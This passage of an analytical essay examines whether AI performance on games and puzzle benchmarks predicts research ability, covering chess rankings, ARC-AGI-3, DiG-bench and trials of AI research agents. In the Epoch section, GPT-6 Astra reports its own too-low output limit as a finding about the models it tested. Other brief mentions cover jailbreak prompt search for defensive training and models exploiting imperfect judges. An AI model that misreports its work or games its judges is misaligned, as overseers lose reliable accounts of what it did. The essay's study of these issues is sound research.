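| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1164 | 4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 501 | 55 | 96.8% |

Language models have improved quickly at chess. None of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100, the amateur-level program, but about a dozen models in the hobbyist ranking are now rated above it.

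But the order of the models has little to do with their general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is three years old and does not reason before it answers, yet it is more than 1,100 points ahead of GPT-5.5. It was built to continue text, and the ranking gives it the moves so far in standard notation, so it can probably treat the game as a game record to complete. GPT-5.5 was rated only about 100 points above a program that moves at random. More reasoning did not help, as it was rated 523 on its low reasoning setting and 501 on its highest.

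Illegal moves may account for much of GPT-5.5's rating. A model that makes an illegal move may try again, but a second illegal move loses the game. If that limit covers the whole game, as under FIDE's rules, and GPT-5.5 makes an illegal move 3.2% of the time, it would forfeit about 37% of games in which it made 40 moves. GPT-6 Astra, at 0.5%, would forfeit about 2%. A small difference in how well models keep track of the pieces can therefore look like a much larger difference in chess skill.

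GPT-5.5 did far better in another ranking. *ChessBench* (2026), a short analysis written by Claude from that ranking's published figures, puts it second, at 1119, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149. Ratings from different pools are not comparable, but the gap between two models in the same pool predicts how they would score against each other. The 30-point gap here means that Gemini should score about 54% against GPT-5.5. In the hobbyist ranking the gap between the same two models is 1,677 points, so Gemini should win practically every game.

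The test setup can easily make a difference of this size. *ChessBench* reports that giving a Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Rankings also differ in whether the model sees a diagram, how many retries it gets and how long it can reason. Another leaderboard has separate tables for models that reason about a move and models that simply continue the game record, and the two had different leaders in April 2026 (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Setup also affects scores outside chess. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

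The rankings do agree that Gemini models are the best at chess. These models led the hobbyist ranking, the ranking behind *ChessBench* and both of Doroshenko's tables, and Kelly reports that they also led the chess table in Google's arena in early 2026. Google's models seem to be better at chess than their general ability would suggest. Perhaps Google trains them on more chess, but it has not said so.

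Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids some of these problems by asking for a single move in each of 100 positions, so a model can't lose a whole game through one illegal move. The positions appear nowhere else, so it can't have memorised the answers. A program created them by playing six random moves for each side, then having Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched for positions with one best move that the weaker version had missed, and the program discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture.

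When Epoch published the puzzles in December 2025, no leading model solved 40% of them. Five human players each tried 20:

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

Twenty puzzles were too few to rank even human players by strength. Epoch thinks chess has little broader significance, and keeps the benchmark partly because it is cheap to run and plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning. The benchmark also has no opponent, so a model that finds the best move in a fixed position has solved a problem in a closed domain but hasn't beaten an adversary.

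### Chess and research mathematics

Of the benchmarks with scores for many models, the top tier of FrontierMath is the closest to research-level mathematics. Professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks writing its problems, although every problem has a known answer. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's table of results, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, notes that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

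Astra is also a strong chess player, which fits the signal claim, but Fable 5.1 fits it badly. It solved almost nine in ten of these problems but lost all four of its games in the hobbyist ranking, and its rating is nearly 500 points below that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model unsuited to research. Four games are too few to be sure of the gap, since the ranking's margin of error allows Fable 5.1 a rating anywhere from 615 to 1714. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best chess player, came out after OpenAI's table, so the table can't be used to compare its mathematics with the other models'.

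FrontierMath is also becoming less able to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the model answers almost every problem correctly. Open problems can still distinguish the best models. On a set of open problems posed by Erdős, Astra made what MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* calls "a small but real gain", so a near-perfect score on hard problems with known answers does not mean a model can solve most unsolved ones.

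Claude Fable 5, the model that Alpöge used to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, was not among the five best chess players in the ranking behind *ChessBench*. Those five included two models from Gemini's Flash line, which Google designs to be fast and cheap. A forecaster who relied on that ranking in July would have expected the discovery to come from other models. But one discovery can't settle whether the best game players are also the best researchers, especially as a mathematician was guiding Claude Fable 5, and the Gemini models might have found the counterexample if someone had asked them.

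The models behind several of the other proofs have no chess ratings because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released them, so outsiders could not test them. Any correlation between chess and research ability therefore leaves out some of the models that are best at research, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about. Including them could strengthen or weaken the correlation.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests a different kind of game skill. Nine language models each had an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. They could run practice games, read the records and revise their code before the final program faced 13 others, most of them written by people. This partly resembles research, because the model has to find out why its program lost and test a fix.

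The scores correlated only weakly with a widely used index of general intelligence. The rank correlation was 0.26, and GPT-6 Astra, which came first, only tied for fourth on the index. With only nine models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The scores did correlate with those on olympiad programming problems and on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies may be tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks, which would make those benchmarks worse measures of ability, while scores on less famous ones would still correlate with each other.

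The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the strongest opponents during its hour. GPT-6 Astra started playing them while its program was still losing to them, whereas some of the weakest models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring about as well as the third-placed model while practising almost entirely against weaker programs. Choosing a test that your idea will probably fail is also a good habit in a scientist, so a benchmark that recorded such choices might be a better guide to research ability than a win rate. Even Astra's programs won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written programs.

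### Chess and intelligence in people

Chess is a weaker sign of general ability in people than its reputation suggests. In a 2016 meta-analysis summarised in *ChessBench*, Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability. The correlation was highest for numerical ability, at 0.35, and fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 among adults and rated players. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. Practice probably accounts for much more, and among people who have all practised for years, a little extra intelligence may not make much difference.

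Learning chess does not seem to make people much better at other things either. Psychologists call improvement in a skill very different from the one practised "far transfer". Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments in which schools taught children chess, and found small to moderate gains in mathematics and other skills. But many of the experiments compared the chess pupils with children who carried on with their usual lessons, so the excitement of a new activity or extra attention from a teacher may have produced much of the benefit. The gains tended to be smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those that gave the other children a new activity too.

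The samples behind the 0.24 correlation for people and Epoch's 0.73 for models are too different to show that game skill is a much better signal in machines. Burgoyne and colleagues' correlation comes largely from people of broadly similar age and education, while some of Epoch's benchmarks cover everything from GPT-2 XL, which could barely write a coherent page, to models used for professional software development. The correlation in people would also be much higher if psychologists gave the same chess and reasoning tests to everyone from toddlers to professors.

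## Can a game test the ability to discover?

Chess players know the rules before they start. Several research teams have built games that hide the rules, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. Skill at these games should be better evidence of research ability than skill at chess, because finding unknown rules by experiment is a large part of science.

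### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and can press up to five keys, undo an action or select a square. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge helps little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have worked out so far.

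The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. (The foundation's printed formula would allow 1.32, but its explanation and *VISTA* (2026), which tests agents on the public games, both give 1.15.) An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels have more weight. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. With weights of 1 to 5, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Only actions count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

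The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so an average person would probably score well below 100%.

### What the gap between setups means

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
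| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% comes from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and the 79% from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the setup. This is presumably an adapted score, like the 100% it lists for GPT-6.2.

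The standard setup gives every company's model the same short prompt and discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued in July that the standard setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was.

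Neither setup tells the model anything about the games, so most of the gap probably reflects memory rather than the ability to discover rules. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup but at least 96.7% on the adapted one. The adapted setup is closer to research, because a scientist who forgot each day why they had run the previous day's experiment would also struggle. The standard setup tests a narrower skill that researchers also need, deciding what to write down. Fable 5.2 seems to be better at that than GPT-6.2 Astra, although both are close to perfect when they can keep their reasoning.

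Some teams have gone further and given the model a method of investigation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has observed so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games in July. Those games are easier than the private ones, and the team used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Even so, Schema clearly helped, since it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games from 13% to 95%.

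GPT-6 Astra did something similar in September, when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. By December, an open model on a single graphics processor could score 75.56 on a contest's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how its agents tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses.

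Unlike AlphaZero, these systems don't need millions of practice attempts, which is more than a researcher could usually make. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

However, a model may discover less than it seems to if it has already learned what puzzle games are usually like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the pattern doesn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

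### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test discovery without also testing eyesight. Its 70 games consist of short strings of text, and most have fewer than ten possible actions. In one game, the player learns to build a bridge by activating an object marked "n", then meets a barrier too wide for the bridge. Many of the games have a "creative mode", a sandbox where experiments don't use up the limited supply of steps. There the player can discover that standing on a "~" triples the effect. The player can then return to the level and carry the "~" to the barrier. Other games have stranger laws, such as lilies that grow only on the graves of roses.

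Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench does not penalise extra exploration within the step limit. This is a sensible choice for a test of discovery, because an informative experiment may not bring the player closer to the goal.

In tests between May and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and the weakest model, a small Qwen, won one. Even with the best model chosen separately for each game, their combined score on the two hardest of the seven tiers was only 9 out of 20.

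The team also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, but no strategy advice. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules itself, and it almost stopped using creative mode. This is good evidence that DiG-bench measures discovery, because Gemini could do nearly everything else the games required.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 did not guarantee success on DiG-bench. Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5 with extra software, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than Opus 5 alone on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. *Schema* (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra won more of the 21 public DiG-bench games, lost fewer lives and tested its hypotheses more systematically with a program-writing approach than without one.

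The human baseline is weak. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but Battleday and colleagues recruited players partly from puzzle-solving communities and do not report how often players failed. Some people spent more than an hour on a single game. The 100% that Clark reports for "individual humans" in *Import AI 469* combines the successes of many players, and no individual is known to have beaten all 70 games. He contrasts that figure with the best models' 20% on the hardest tier, and guesses that AI will reach human parity by the middle of 2027.

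Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but it finished every level of the five rewritten games, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The new versions only approximated the originals, but the result suggests that Gemini struggled in March more with reading the grid than with working out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception was not the problem, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it used software designed by a team at Duke University. But that software let Opus run code on its past observations, so Opus may have avoided the difficulty of reading the grid. On another game, Opus scored zero with or without the software.

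### Choosing the most informative question

A player who has to experiment must also choose which experiment to run. Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* describes how Valerio Pepe and his colleagues at MIT studied this choice. In their version of Battleship, one teammate asks questions about where the ships are hidden and the other answers, and the team tries to sink every ship in as few moves as possible.

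Expected information gain measures how much a player should expect an answer to reduce their uncertainty. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is always truthful, and p is the probability of a yes, the gain in bits is

EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In a small example, a ship two squares long is hidden on a 3×3 grid. It can lie in 12 equally likely positions, six horizontal and six vertical. The table shows how many of these positions cover each square.

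| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A shot at the central square hits in 4 cases out of 12, so it gains 0.92 bits on average. A shot at a corner hits in only 2 and gains 0.65. Asking whether the ship is horizontal gains a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, because either answer removes half the positions. Asking about one exact position gains only 0.41, because the answer is no in 11 cases out of 12. The player still has to weigh information against progress, since asking about direction can't hit the ship, while a shot at the centre has a one-in-three chance.

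At first the 42 human players beat Llama-4-Scout, a small, cheap model from Meta, while GPT-5 did better than both. Pepe and his colleagues then made the models look one turn ahead and favour informative questions and shots that were likely to hit. They also found players were more accurate when they communicated in short pieces of code rather than English. With these changes, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 two-thirds of the time at about a hundredth of the cost, and on average needed seven fewer moves than the human players.

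Much of Llama's initial weakness was therefore in choosing questions, and a fairly standard statistical method could correct it. The method should help in a laboratory when scientists already have a list of hypotheses, as King's robot Adam did for yeast genes, but it is less useful when they don't. Yuanqi Du, a chemistry researcher who was not part of the study, told Scientific American that understanding the whole range of hypotheses is "the hardest part". Battleship's rules supply that range, and its answers are much clearer than most chemical or biological measurements.

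### Judging a game, and inventing one

Research also involves deciding which problems deserve attention. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of judgement. They described 121 two-player games, most of them new variants of Tic-Tac-Toe, to language models and more than 450 people. The models and people judged how fair or how fun a game would be, without playing it.

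Questions about a game's fairness often have a correct answer, because a computer can estimate the result of perfect play. Collins and colleagues had these estimates for 78 of the games and measured how much of their variation each set of judgements explained. People's judgements explained 62%, GPT-4's 31% when it answered directly, o3's 71% and GPT-5's 82%. A program that played the games out with tree search did best, at 89%. GPT-5's judgements were closer than o3's to the estimates but further from people's judgements, presumably because people make mistakes about games they have never played.

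There is no correct answer to how fun a game is, and the models' judgments of fun were more erratic than their judgments of fairness. Reasoning models generally came closer to people's opinions than other models did, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently better. Choosing a research problem is more like judging fun than fairness, because no calculation can settle whether a question is interesting. Choosing a problem also depends on knowing what other researchers have done, which judging a new variant of Tic-Tac-Toe does not require.

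Hassabis's test for true invention, creating a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go", is harder still. Researchers could roughly measure depth by training a program like AlphaZero on the new game and counting the clearly separate skill levels between a beginner and the best version. They might count a new level each time the stronger player can expect to score 0.76 against the weaker one. Human judges would still have to assess elegance and worthiness, and people took centuries to find out how much there was to study in Go.

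GameSmith showed that language models can already design games, but its developers wanted useful training material, not games that people would study for generations. Even short puzzles are hard for people to invent. The ARC Prize Foundation's designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to build one. An AI that passed Hassabis's test would have shown something close to the ability to choose a good research problem, since both require judging what will be worth years of effort.

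### Do the scores match research results?

In ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench, a player carries out the middle steps of research on a small scale by forming a hypothesis about the rules, testing it, interpreting the result and trying again. Battleship mainly involves choosing which test to run, and judging new games is related to choosing which problem to study. None of these tasks requires a player to decide whether a finding is new to science or important.

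ARC-AGI-3 also leaves the player to work out the goal, but the designers have already chosen it, so the player is not choosing a problem. Advancing to the next level confirms that the player has found the goal. Skill at inferring this kind of goal may not generalize far. Mowshowitz writes that "what did the user want me to do" is an extremely hard problem for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on the adapted setup.

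ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the foundation's games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks do. After GPT-6 Astra's result, the foundation acknowledged that, unlike the real world, the games have predictable mechanics and fixed goals, and said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

Neither the foundation nor Battleday and colleagues compare models' scores with their research results, but the dates allow a rough check. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, when no publicly available model had a verified ARC-AGI-3 score above 8%. Models reached scores near 100% only in September. Low scores on the benchmark therefore did not mean that mathematical discoveries were far off. The internal model may have been better at the games than any public one, and the standard setup lowered the public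 models' scores. But the two tasks also require different strengths, because ARC-AGI-3 excludes by design the specialist knowledge needed for a proof in number theory or geometry.

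## Which parts of research lack what a game provides?

An AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture months before any public model could reliably work out the rules of a small puzzle game, so AI is not learning to do the parts of research in the order that people find them difficult. How much each part resembles a game may be a better predictor. A game supplies a goal, a set of legal moves, an instant and exact score, and unlimited practice.

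Some researchers worried early on that few other tasks provide all four. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, noted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that every success so far had come where a computer could simulate the world perfectly. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more concerned that a program could score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Tay learned to post racist insults, which were very engaging, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

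### Five research tasks compared

| Task | Goal | Legal moves | Instant, exact score | Unlimited practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes, in a proof assistant | Yes | Nearly, if someone supplies the statements |
| Designing an algorithm | Yes, once someone decides what to minimise | Yes | Mostly, though tests can miss errors | Yes |
| Machine-learning experiments | Only when there is an agreed measure | Any program the researcher can write | No, results take hours and vary between runs | No, each trial uses expensive processors |
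| Laboratory biology | Sometimes | Not fully known | No | No |
| Choosing a research question | No | No | No, the answer may take decades | No |

The first two rows include nearly all the discoveries made with AlphaZero's method, as well as the mathematical proofs of 2026. Machine-learning experiments are an intermediate case. They run entirely on a computer, and a researcher can often measure success with one number, such as how well a model predicts text. But the trials are slow. In one project described below, each repeat of an experiment took about seven hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need 35,000 years to run 44 million trials, the number of practice games AlphaZero played.

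Biology poses a further difficulty because cells may respond to an experiment in ways nobody has thought of. Choosing a research question has none of the four properties. A scientist who picks a poor question may never find out what a better one would have led to.

### How DeepMind picks its problems

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science, explains how his team chooses problems in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). The team looks for "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution would make many other discoveries possible. From these it selects the ones that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within ten years.

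Neither criterion requires a problem to resemble a game, but Kohli's reasons why protein folding suited AI are closer to the table above. There was a vast number of possible structures to search, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of data. The data replaced the practice that a game provides, and Kohli puts its cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single protein's structure.

GNoME, DeepMind's system for finding new materials, had part of what a game provides. Physicists know the laws that determine whether a crystal is stable, but calculating this directly takes a lot of computation. GNoME learned to approximate the calculation from about 48,000 known stable materials. It then proposed 2.2 million new ones and predicted that 380,000 would be stable enough to be useful. GNoME could therefore score stability with fairly little computation, but it had no similar score for whether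 a chemist can make a given material or whether the material does anything useful. Because laboratories still have to find that out, DeepMind's estimate that GNoME delivered 800 years' worth of scientific progress is best read as a count of predictions.

A team that picks problems with measurable goals and plentiful data will succeed more often than one that has to take whatever problems arise in its field. DeepMind's record is therefore a good guide to such problems but not to the rest of science. Optimism about problems with an exact score has been justified. Kohli wrote in early 2026 that AI had not yet solved a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics but that it was only a matter of time, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that November.

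Kohli also describes a "specification problem" that resembles Microsoft's trouble with Tay. Scientists who use AI agents to generate hypotheses have to state the problem extremely precisely, or the agents tend to find a solution that breaks an unstated assumption. A colleague would usually know that the assumption mattered. Part of the researcher's work is therefore to turn a vague question into something more like a game.

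### Two papers that AI agents could not write

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. Most evaluations of progress towards it use automatically scored tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. If much of AI research has no automatic score, these evaluations could make full automation look closer than it is.

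Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with a larger team, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The two groups of researchers then marked the results on the conference's scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

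The persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

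The agents went wrong when they interpreted their experiments. The persona agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore three approaches, but it settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests that could easily have missed a real effect, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

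AlphaZero's exploration bonus guards against this mistake by sending the search back to moves it has barely tried. Rechecking a move takes a fraction of a second, but retesting a research idea may take a day, so someone has to judge which failed ideas deserve another try.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now well behind the best available. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but a single measurement can't show that the gap is growing.

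### Why research agents plateau

Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, described a similar pattern in a 2026 talk. She said that when the best agents and human experts work on the same open problems, the agents improve early and then stall, while the people keep improving (Air Street Press, *Beyond hill climbing*, 2026). Agents are good at varying and combining known methods. In MLGym, her team's test environment for AI research, agents could raise a benchmark score by adjusting settings and swapping network designs, but they did not invent a method that an expert would adopt.

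In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high.

Agents have improved a lot since then. Kirgis and colleagues list several 2026 experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model and one on using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In each case, the agents could measure their progress automatically. On such tasks, agents may now plateau above the human level, or plateau much later.

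Raileanu attributes the plateau mainly to the lack of a signal of progress. In Go, a move either helps to win or it doesn't, whereas much of the work in science is deciding what counts as progress. But RE-Bench's problems did have scores, and the agents still levelled off, so scoring the final result is evidently not enough to prevent a plateau.

Raileanu's account of hill climbing helps explain why. Suppose seven methods, each a small change from the last, score 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9. An agent that starts with the first method and accepts only improvements will stop at 5. To reach 9, it has to pass through the methods that score 4 and 2. Her historical example is the personal computer. Nobody in the 1800s could have built one by improving the abacus, because the computer depended on the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals.

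Games also include moves that look like setbacks but lead to better results, such as the first move of Strassen's algorithm. AlphaZero and AlphaTensor could learn to recognize these moves from an enormous number of complete games, but a research agent has far fewer complete projects to learn from. Unlimited practice may therefore matter more than the exact score, because a system learns through practice to value a step before its benefit appears.

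Raileanu suggests keeping a varied population of ideas and rewarding them for being new and interesting as well as for performing well. Nobody knows how to measure how interesting an idea is, so for now she uses a language model to judge what a person would find interesting. Her team used a related method to find varied prompts that get past a model's safety training, and a model trained on the results became harder to jailbreak. This is encouraging, but checking whether a prompt has worked is easier than checking whether a scientific idea is worth keeping.

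### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

Much of a research organisation's ordinary work lies somewhere between a proof and the choice of a research question. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on 11 such tasks that its employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

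The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A chess program that made a similar error would soon lose games, but nothing in the experiment's output showed Astra that its own design was at fault.

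Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Over a similar period, models improved much faster at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. The two results aren't on the same scale, but someone who had seen only the game results could easily have expected the models to do better at work than they did.

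Epoch's standard also does not capture some progress. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts. At 99% on each, it will meet all 20 in 82% of attempts. A fairly small improvement can therefore turn a task that people must always check into one they can mostly hand over. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. Removing tasks that models have mastered also keeps the average score down.

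### Hypotheses in the laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a laboratory test of 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed. Of these, 35, or about 11%, bound to their intended targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). That success rate can be very useful to a laboratory, which can test a few hundred candidates and keep the ones that work. The goal was unusually clear for biology, since a protein either binds to its target or does not. But binding is only an early step towards a drug, and 322 results provide far less practice than a game-playing program gets.

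Unlike a design, which only has to work, a hypothesis also makes a claim about nature. Kohli reports that partners including Imperial College London and Stanford University tested some of the hypotheses produced by Google's AI co-scientist in laboratory experiments, with promising results. In the Stanford project, the co-scientist proposed that three kinds of drug, all of which change how cells switch genes on and off, might reduce liver scarring. Researchers tried them on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, and two of the three reduced scarring.

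This is better evidence of research ability than the co-scientist's rediscovery of a known result at Imperial, because the experiment could have shown the hypotheses were wrong. But people chose the disease and ran the experiments, and many drugs that work in cultured tissue fail in patients.

AI was helping researchers choose experiments years before language models could propose hypotheses. In 2019 Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a neural network to search a large digital library of molecules for new antibiotics. Within hours it picked out halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug candidate that turned out to kill drug-resistant bacteria. The network reduced the number of molecules to test but didn't make each test faster, so laboratory work may limit the pace of biology even if AI's hypotheses become much better.

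### Can models learn to judge open-ended work?

If a model could judge research reliably, its verdicts could serve as the missing score, and developers could train other models to earn good ones. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this idea, since their model could apparently recognise a weak paper more easily than it could write a strong one. Their agents had to submit drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections that the human experts later made. One self-review, for example, criticised the agent for testing only "hand-picked" personality traits, as did the human reviewer. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

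But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Even the harsher reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Training a better judge would require examples of good and bad research, but human verdicts are unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. A model trained to score well with an imperfect judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as the attackers learned to exploit KataGo's.

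The other hope is that skill gained on verifiable tasks spreads to open-ended ones without a new kind of score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers marked the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a year ago the models' work was "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Models have therefore improved at a task with no automatic score, but developers may also have trained them on similar tasks, so the improvement may not have spread from verifiable ones. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the bar seems to be lower than what a working researcher needs. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

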